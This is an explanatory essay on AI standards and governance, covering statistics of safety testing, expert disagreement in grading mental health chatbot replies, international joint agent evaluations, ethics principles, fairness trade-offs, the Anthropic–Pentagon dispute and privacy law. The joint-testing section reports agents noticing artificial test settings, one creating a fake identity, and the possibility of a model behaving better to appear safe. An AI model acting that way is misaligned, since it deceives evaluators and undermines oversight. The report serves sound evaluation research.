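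| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | About 3 million | 1 |

Two competent laboratories can also reach different verdicts on the same system by chance. Suppose a standard requires no failures in 300 trials, and a system actually fails 0.2% of the time. It passes with probability 0.998^300, or about 55%, so two laboratories that test it separately will disagree about half the time. Longer tests help with systems that are clearly good or clearly bad, but some systems will always be close enough to the limit for chance to decide the result.

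These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a laboratory makes its 300 questions by rewording 30 originals, and all versions of a question succeed or fail together, it has effectively run 30 trials and the upper bound is 9.5%. Attackers look for questions that make the system fail, so a bound based on ordinary questions does not apply to attacks.

### Where to put the pass mark

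Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report led from Oxford University, gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

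Nobody could establish the aviation figure by testing alone, because it would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft in constant flight. Aircraft engineers can instead calculate much of the risk from how individual parts fail, and add backups. Bisconti and Galisai write that many AI systems have no comparable account of their inner workings that would count as engineering proof of safety, so the evidence has to come from tests, statistics and structured argument.

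The pass mark also requires a judgement about harm. Let each successful use of a system be worth *b*, and let each failure do harm *h*. If *f* is the failure rate, the system does more good than harm when

*f* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If a failure is 50 times as bad as a success is good, the limit is about 2%, and 300 trials without a failure are enough to show that the system meets it. If a failure is 10,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.01%, and the laboratory needs about 30,000 such trials. The test measures the failure rate, but someone has to decide how much benefit to assign to a success and how much harm to a failure. The people who benefit from the successes may also not be the people harmed by the failures, in which case showing that the total benefit exceeds the total harm will not persuade everyone.

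Developers of frontier models mostly avoid calculating how likely or severe a harm is. They tend to use capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds often leave out external factors, such as the threat landscape. A model that can help with a cyberattack is more dangerous if many people want to attack and the likely targets have weak defences, even though its test score is the same.

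### When experts disagree about a good answer

Measuring a failure rate also requires agreement on what counts as a failure, but the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's mental health answers for OpenAI often disagreed. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined such disagreement much more closely in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*.

The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of people with various mental health problems, from mild to severe, and collected 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated every reply independently without knowing which model had written it. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, and produced 8,640 ratings in total.

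The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor. The eight qualities scored between 0.087 and 0.295.

| What the reply risked doing | Average deviation between ratings, in points |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
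| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Punishing ADHD-related behaviour | 0.461 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, the most safety-critical items. Disagreement was marginally greater on replies about hallucinations, but the broader pattern holds. Disagreement was 0.137 points higher for suicide than for ADHD, with a 95% range of 0.024 to 0.256, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the gap could be small.

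Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different ideas of good care. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not seek help. Expert C paid most attention to cultural context and wanted the chatbot to be explicit about its limits. When rating how explicit the replies were about those limits, Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Expert A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. If a standard set the pass mark at 3, a company's result would depend on which psychiatrist the laboratory had hired, because Expert A would pass practically every reply and Expert C would fail at least 92% of them.

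Three people cannot represent a profession, and they might have agreed more with longer training. The correlations would also be low if most of the replies were about equally good, since there would be few real differences to detect. These explanations account less well for the 92% figure, which comes from a consistent difference in what two experts demand.

A standard could address some of this by using narrower questions. "Did the reply include a reminder that it came from an AI that cannot provide treatment?" has a yes-or-no answer, and two laboratories would probably agree on it. The committee would still have to decide whether every reply needs such a reminder, which Experts A and C disagree about. The test could also give repeatable results but miss harmful replies, since a reply can include the reminder and still be harmful.

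### What government institutes learned by testing together

The members of NAAIMES have run three joint tests to find out how far their methods agree. The first, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, treated it more as a way to explore questions of method than as a test of whether the model was safe. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that even minor differences in method could affect the results. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second test, which looked at whether results change with the language. Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, say the second test's lessons included that scoring is inherently subjective and translation imperfect.

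The third and largest test covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine members took part. In one half of the test, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, and others put private information at risk. A model passed an openly malicious task only if it refused outright.

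The better model passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%. With 156 tasks and a single run, a result of 46% has a margin of about 8 points either way from sampling error alone, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. The overall gap between the two models is much too large for sampling error to explain.

Human annotators and two AI judges then graded the same behaviour. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. One judge's average was about 23%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. Disagreement of that size can greatly change a result. If humans pass 46% of tasks and a judge disagrees on 23%, the judge's pass rate could be anywhere from 23% to 69%. In practice the judges were usually too lenient, for example classing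 a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

Human annotators also sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was acceptable, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some agents noticed that the setting was artificial. One created a fake identity for an official application and advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". This agent may have behaved worse than it would have in a real case, whereas a model acting to appear safe would behave better. A laboratory therefore cannot correct for test awareness by adding a margin in one direction.

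The other half of the exercise measured hacking skill with ten attempts at each task. On a set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on only some of its attempts, and the second model solved 39 on only some. A laboratory that tried each task once could have recorded many of these as successes or failures. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and fell little after that.

UK AISI says its earlier exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", but the results were more mixed this time. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process hardly helped. Raising the temperature made one of the two models perform worse and barely affected the other. Faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the failed tasks, so some failures may reflect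 the environment more than the model's ability.

The exercise did not directly test whether independent laboratories get the same answer. Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests and sent the results to the other institutes for grading, and in the hacking tests the institutes divided the variations among themselves. It would be a better check if several institutes separately tested the same model with the same written method and compared results.

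In February 2026 NIST (2026) described the network's agreement on automated tests as a "preliminary consensus", and the guidance followed in July. Under the guidance, laboratories should use the same scoring rules whenever they compare models, report the uncertainty in their results, and record the model version, provider and settings. They may vary the prompts when testing the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. UK AISI expects the agreement to make evaluations more comparable (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

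The guidance mainly covers automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, including where to set the pass mark. The network plans to address agents next.

Public reports often make safety tests even harder to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers' accounts of outside assessments vary widely and often give little detail about methods. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. More testing will produce comparable evidence only if outsiders can see what each tester did.

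### Which problems need more science

Ziosi and colleagues, a group of 29, give a reason to set standards before researchers have solved all these problems. They sort the open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI by what stands in the way of solving them.

Some problems persist because scientists or engineers have not reached a consensus. One example is test awareness, which researchers have no settled way to detect when a model doesn't mention it. A committee cannot write a reliable test for something nobody knows how to measure, so these problems need research.

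Other problems arise because frontier AI conflicts with established risk management. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, calls for an organisation to identify its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer. Suppose one company trains a general model, a second adapts it for medical notes, and a hospital connects it to its patient records. The second company is both a customer and a producer, and a fault may appear only where the hospital's software meets the model. Someone has to redefine who is responsible for what, because more experiments will not settle who should have checked that connection.

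In a third group of cases, people agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all. Risk managers accept that developers should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A regulator could require such a list now, although methods for anticipating misuse are immature and the first lists would have gaps.

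The report identifies seven problems in setting the scope and objectives of risk management. Four concern implementation, three concern conflict with established frameworks, and none is a lack of scientific consensus. Science probably matters least in planning, so the proportions may differ for testing. Even so, unsettled science is a poor excuse for a company's failure to write down how its product could be misused.

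### General methods and separate limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards cover process and evidence, while sector standards set limits. This offers a way around the technical obstacles, but it depends on a looser definition of repeatability, under which two laboratories could get different answers from a chatbot as long as their measurements stay stable when conditions vary within a stated range.

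A laboratory would first measure the system under fixed conditions. It would then vary conditions that change in real use, such as prompt wording or hardware, and report how much the results changed. The developer would supply a packaged test environment so that others could rerun the tests. The standard would also specify which changes to a model or its data require a new assessment, because the old certificate might no longer describe the system accurately.

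A safety measurement could be called stable if laboratories' results differ by no more than chance would explain. If a system fails 2% of the time and two laboratories each run 3,000 independent trials, their measured rates should differ by less than about 0.7 percentage points in 95% of cases. With 300 trials each, the margin is about 2.2 points, which is more than the failure rate itself. A standard could therefore set a minimum number of trials and require an investigation when two laboratories' results differ by more than the expected margin.

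A sector standard would then set the numerical limits. A standard for diagnostic software could set the minimum share of sick patients the system must detect and of healthy patients it must clear, and require its confidence estimates to be accurate for different groups of patients. A rail standard could use the same types of tests with quite different limits. Where nobody knows a suitable limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and watching for early signs of harm.

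This division of work is sensible and lets committees begin before every dispute is settled. But it leaves the hardest choices to the sector committees, which would face the same disagreement as the three psychiatrists. A company with an unsafe product could also meet the general standard by following every step and honestly documenting a high failure rate, if no sector committee had set a limit.

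General-purpose chatbots fit the scheme least well. People in distress confide in the same product that others use for homework and coding, and its developer may never have offered it as a medical tool. Health limits that apply only to products sold for health care will miss many of these conversations, but limits that apply to any chatbot someone might consult about suicide will cover nearly all chatbots.

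## Whether shared ethical principles settle real cases

A committee setting limits for chatbots could start with the ethical principles that companies, governments and campaign groups have published. These principles are very similar, but they settle fewer cases than their similarity suggests, because people who use the same word often want different things, and the principles rarely specify who should decide when they disagree.

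### What the guidelines have in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. They searched four websites that list such documents, searched Google for phrases like "AI principles", and followed references until they found nothing new. They accepted texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, up to April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

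| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | What different writers want under this heading |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Disclosure of source code, of a system's limits, of how it uses data, or of investments in AI |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Less bias, a right to challenge decisions, or a fairer share of AI's benefits |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | Protection from discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury |
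| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability of developers, of designers, of institutions or of the whole industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Better data security, less data collection, certificates or new laws |

Some of this agreement comes from the way the researchers grouped the tags. A company that promises to test for bias and a trade union that wants workers to share in AI's profits both count towards the 68. Groups also differed on how to make AI more transparent. Data protection authorities and non-profit groups mainly proposed audits, which let outsiders inspect the systems, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some demands conflict outright, as when one guideline calls for larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias and another calls for people to have more control over whether anyone uses their data.

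A larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), found much the same pattern. It covered 200 documents from 37 countries, mostly from two public collections, and sorted their contents into 17 principles. The most common were again transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, along with a broad reliability and safety group that appeared in 78% of documents. Guidelines from companies such as Telefónica, Tieto and Sage are in both reviews, so the second partly counts the same documents again.

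Companies and governments each wrote 24% of the 200 documents, and most of the rest came from civil society groups, non-profit organisations and universities. Their priorities differed somewhat. Governments mentioned transparency most often (89.5% of their documents), civil society groups fairness (88.2%), and companies reliability (87.5%), which their customers already pay for.

Large parts of the world are almost absent from the two reviews. The 2019 review had 20 documents from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none issued by an African or South American country. The later one had 58 from the United States, seven from Latin America and one from Africa. Neither team searched for texts in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi, and Corrêa and colleagues warn that the gaps partly reflect where and how they looked. They cite a study that found data protection and privacy laws in 17 of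 the African Union's 55 member states, so African governments had considered some of these questions. The two reviews establish only that institutions in richer countries tend to use the same vocabulary.

Agreements between states go further than a company's guidelines, since governments have to approve the wording. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites an announcement that 42 countries had adopted the OECD's AI principles that year. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* describes a Recommendation that UNESCO issued in 2021, with ten principles including safety, fairness and "proportionality and do no harm". Neither the OECD principles nor the UNESCO Recommendation is a binding treaty.

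*From What to How* (2019) compares the OECD's principles with four other sets, including one from Beijing published in the same month. It finds an emerging consensus but calls it fragile, because the sets use slightly different terms and nobody can be sure that their writers meant the same thing. For example, the OECD lists transparency and explainability as a principle, while the Beijing text puts both under the instruction to "be ethical".

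### Why medicine's principles work better

Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, accepts that AI guidelines have converged on principles that closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics. But he doubts that they will have the same effect, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

A doctor and a patient broadly want the same outcome, and the doctor has a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. A developer who writes software to price insurance works for the insurer and owes no such duty to the people whose premiums the software sets.

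Medicine also has a long history of correcting itself, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules of the 1970s followed a study that had left Black men with syphilis untreated. Over time, doctors' codes gave more weight to patients' choices. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history to draw on.

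The two remaining differences concern how agreed principles are applied and enforced. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents that turn "do no harm" into advice on a particular case, while most methods for building values into software have been tried only in universities. A negligent doctor can also lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled by a professional association can usually keep working.

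Mittelstadt's best evidence concerns codes of conduct in general. A review of earlier studies found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Another study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students.

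He also argues that "fairness" and "dignity" are "essentially contested concepts", meaning that reasonable people can disagree about what each concept requires. Even if everyone agrees that a hiring program should be fair, that does not justify any particular rule, such as a quota or a ban on using postcodes. Whoever proposes the rule has to argue for it separately. Sharing such principles is therefore only the first of the four levels of agreement.

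The usual reply is that a shared vocabulary still gives auditors and lawmakers a starting point. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, where no formal standard exists, a company's internal auditors should check a system against the company's own principles before release. If the company has promised to avoid unfair bias, its auditors can at least ask whether the system is unfairly biased. Corrêa and colleagues likewise think their 17 principles indicate what future laws should protect. Although 98% of the documents in their sample offered only non-binding guidance, they also cite a rise in the number of AI-related bills passed into law, from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021.

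Mittelstadt's view is compatible with this reply. He wrote that the approach could count as a success if it led to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. He also suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. The EU's AI Act has since given regulators some of the powers he found missing, which weakens his fourth point in Europe. It weakens his point about contested concepts much less, because a regulator enforcing "fairness" still has to choose what it means.

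### Two kinds of fairness that exclude each other

Sometimes no system can satisfy every reasonable meaning at once. Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants the police will arrest again. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the police will rearrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, the program flags 80% of the people who will be rearrested, and 80% of its flags are correct.

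| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the police will rearrest | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, people the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| People it flags in total | 500 | 200 |
| People it flags wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| People the police will not rearrest | 500 | 800 |
| Share of these whom it flags wrongly (the false positive rate) | 20% | 5% |

Two correct calculations can support opposite views of whether the program is fair. Its maker can point out that a flag means the same thing in both groups, while a defendant in group A who will stay out of trouble can point out that the program is four times as likely to flag him as a similar person in group B.

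Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be the share of a group who will be rearrested, *v* the share of flags that are correct, and *s* the share of future rearrests that the program finds. Then

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. A more accurate program narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. If 95% of flags were correct, the rates would fall to about 4.2% and 1.1%, but group A's would still be four times as high.

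This happened with COMPAS, a program American courts have used to assess defendants. ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims held. The reoffending rate was 51% among the Black defendants and 39% among the white ones. With those rates, if a program's high-risk ratings were equally likely to be correct for both groups and it gave them to the same share of reoffenders in each, its false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

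The recorded rates may themselves be unfair. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, a program that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce the difference, and choosing between these measures will not correct it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a simple flag. They considered three conditions:

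1. Scores are accurate within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are rearrested.
2. People who will be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who will not be rearrested have the same average score in both groups.

The reason these conflict takes only a few lines. Call the average score in the second condition *x* and the one in the third *y*. If scores are accurate, the average score across a whole group equals *p*, so

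*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

For any given *x* and *y*, only one value of *p* normally solves this equation, so two groups with different rearrest rates cannot share the same *x* and *y*. The exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the equation holds for every *p*. All three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal rates or the program never errs. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect prediction, and that the result applies equally to human judges.

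The proof does not establish which condition to give up, and the answer plausibly depends on what a score leads to. If a high score means jail, the false positive rate matters a great deal, because it measures how often the program wrongly gives innocent people high scores. If a high score brings extra support, the people whom the program misses may have the stronger complaint. A technical standard can specify a measure for each use and give the reasons, whereas a standard that only requires a system to be "fair" lets the seller pick whichever measure the system passes.

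### Whose values an AI system should follow

Another popular principle is that AI should follow human values, but it doesn't specify whose. Corrêa and colleagues quote IBM's advice that designers should align AI with the "norms and values of your user group". They contrast this with another document's recommendation that people should determine how developers collect and use their data. The users of the British police's face-matching system are the police, who wanted more leads, but the people in the custody photographs might well have preferred the stricter threshold. Jobin and colleagues found the same uncertainty about who should benefit from AI, with answers including customers, society, humanity and "all sentient creatures".

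Participants at the February 2026 meeting differed over what "safety" covers, and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* contains the same difference. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Yet in a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and calls for fair access to data and computing power. The report's narrower scope is reasonable, since the United Nations panel covers the broader concerns. But a government that relies on the report alone will learn little about the questions of fairness on which people disagree most.

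### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over two uses of AI reached the American courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts it from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. In early March he declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a significant supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

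According to Eastman (2026) in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the government's central point is that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A democratic argument also supports the government's side, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of service. Anthropic's supporters can answer that a company may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers wrong, and that a government can buy from someone else without labeling the company a security risk.

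The two positions differ only over uses that are lawful but that Anthropic prohibits. Its prohibition on mass surveillance matters because the law may permit some forms of it, such as the mass analysis of commercially available data that Stout worries about. Both sides could sign a declaration in favour of privacy and human control of weapons without giving up anything they argued for. They disagree about whether the supplier or the state decides what those principles rule out.

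The courts have so far answered narrower questions. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. It did not have to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. In August a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

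On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the Secretary skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) noted on 20 November that the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, and so thought the full court would probably agree to rehear this one. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while the California ruling stands against the other designation.

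## Where privacy rules for AI agree and where they conflict

Privacy rules should be easier to agree on than rules about fairness or human values, because more than a hundred countries already have binding privacy laws. These laws have much in common, partly because many build on principles that the OECD issued in 1980. An organisation may normally collect personal data only for a stated purpose, and only as much as that purpose requires. It must keep the data secure, and people can ask it to show, correct or delete what it holds on them.

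Legislators wrote these rules mostly with databases in mind, such as a shop's list of customers. All of the rules are hard to apply to training a language model on scraped text, which software copies in bulk from websites.

| Shared rule | A shop's customer list | A model trained on scraped text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | The shop uses addresses for deliveries | People wrote forum posts to get advice, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose |
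| Minimal collection | The shop has no need to know a customer's religion | More text tends to make a better model, and nobody knows in advance which pages will matter |
| Security | The shop controls who can open the list | Users may get personal data out of the model just by asking questions |
| Individual rights | The shop finds the customer's entry and deletes it | The model has no entry to find, and most people don't know that the developer used their data |

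### Does a model contain personal data?

If an AI model contains personal data, anyone who runs a copy is processing that data, and a person's right to deletion may apply to the model itself. Otherwise, privacy law covers only the training data, users' prompts and the model's answers.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German regulator, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models don't store personal data. Software first cuts text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of numbers that capture which fragments tend to follow which. "Mü" often comes before "ller", but it can also come before "he", as in "Mühe", the German word for effort. The Commissioner therefore concluded that the model holds patterns of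 language and nothing that relates to a particular Mia Müller.

Single letters aren't about anyone either, yet a file full of them can be a medical record, so that argument isn't enough on its own. Hamburg answers that a file gives back exactly what someone put into it, whereas no key turns a model back into its training text. Extracting personal data from a model usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires expertise, money and access to the original data to check the results. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort.

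Earlier evidence had already suggested that extracting personal data can take little effort. In a 2023 study, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used about 200 dollars' worth of queries to extract more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT, some of which included people's contact details. OpenAI could block that method once it knew about it. But an attacker who obtains a phone number can check it by calling it, without access to the training data.

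The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position five months after Hamburg. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) holds that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of getting such data through queries, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A model tuned to imitate one person's voice can never qualify, and regulators decide on other models case by case.

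The Board gives no figure for "insignificant", but it considers the risk to each individual, which is stricter than considering the average risk. Suppose a model trained on text about 100 million people readily outputs the home addresses of 1,000 of them. The average risk is only 0.001%, but disclosure is close to certain for those 1,000 people, so the model is not anonymous.

The two positions lead to different results when a hospital buys a chatbot that its developer trained unlawfully. Hamburg would hold only the developer responsible. Under the Board's opinion, if the model still contains personal data, regulators should consider whether the hospital made appropriate checks, for example on where the data came from and whether a court had found a breach. If the developer really has made the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

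Other authorities and lawyers fall between these positions. Hamburg cites the Danish regulator, which compared a model to a statistical report in 2023. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, another German state's authority thinks a person may be identifiable from a model's numbers. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so the answer depends on which prompts are likely in a given application. This seems the most useful approach, because a model can reliably name the head of a government agency, who appears in thousands of documents, but produce no accurate information about his neighbour.

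Courts have since considered the same technical question, whether a model contains its training data, in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which users could retrieve almost word for word with simple prompts. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", since its parameters did not store the pictures it had learned from. Neither court applied data protection law, and the models and evidence differed. Together, the rulings fit the Board's case-by-case approach better than a general rule that models do or do not contain their training data. California's legislature has settled the question for the state's privacy law, which since 2025 has covered personal information in AI systems that can output it.

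### May a company train on personal data without consent?

A developer cannot ask permission from everyone whom a billion web pages mention. In the EU, companies therefore usually rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The EDPB sets out a test in three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to help users can qualify.
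2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, including whether they know that their data is online at all.

Companies can pass this test. In May 2025, Cologne's higher regional court refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, though only in urgent proceedings.

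Sensitive data is a harder problem because the GDPR forbids processing information about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters except in narrow cases, and any large collection of web pages will include some. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading would make large-scale training permanently unlawful. The fact that the pages are public doesn't help much, because someone other than the person it describes may have posted the information.

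#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing both points into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The package's changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its data protection changes have progressed less steadily. Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the clause on legitimate interest in a draft of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described this as final. A draft of 21 May still left the clause out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But the Council restored it in its common position, announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

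According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, and people could object. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if it got there incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

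According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, as regulators had wanted. But it added a rule that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. The GDPR might then not cover a company that buys such data to train AI, though it would still cover the seller, who holds the list of codes.

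None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions come after that. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

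The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the clause a "digital expropriation of Europeans". It reads the text as making any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including chats and posts from decades ago. Cornelißen disagrees, because the ground the clause refers to already includes the test's third step, in which people's rights can outweigh the company's interest. On that reading, the clause changes less than noyb fears. But noyb has a good point about the safeguards, since the right to object and the duty to take protective measures would apply even if the clause didn't mention them.

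A less prominent change, to the rules on reporting data breaches, could matter as much. Companies currently must report a breach unless it is unlikely to cause any risk, while the Council would require a report only when the risk is high. This would reduce paperwork, but regulators would learn less about breaches, whereas supporters of process rules want them to learn more about AI incidents.

#### The United States, China and Brazil

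The United States has no general federal privacy law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) recounts how bills failed in 2022 and 2024, opposed in part by lawmakers who did not want a federal law to replace their own states' protections. Republicans introduced another bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. At a hearing in June, supporters argued that businesses needed one national rule in place of 22 state laws, while critics objected that the bill would weaken the stronger state laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Both sides support privacy but disagree about which level of government should define it.

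Meanwhile, US states continue to legislate on their own. The law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026) reports that nearly half will have a general privacy law by 2027. Louisiana's is fairly typical. It lets residents see, correct, delete and move their data, and opt out of its sale, targeted advertising and some profiling. However, state laws generally exempt publicly available information, which includes much scraped text. An American developer may therefore need no legal ground to scrape a web page, when scraping the same page in Europe would require a balancing test.

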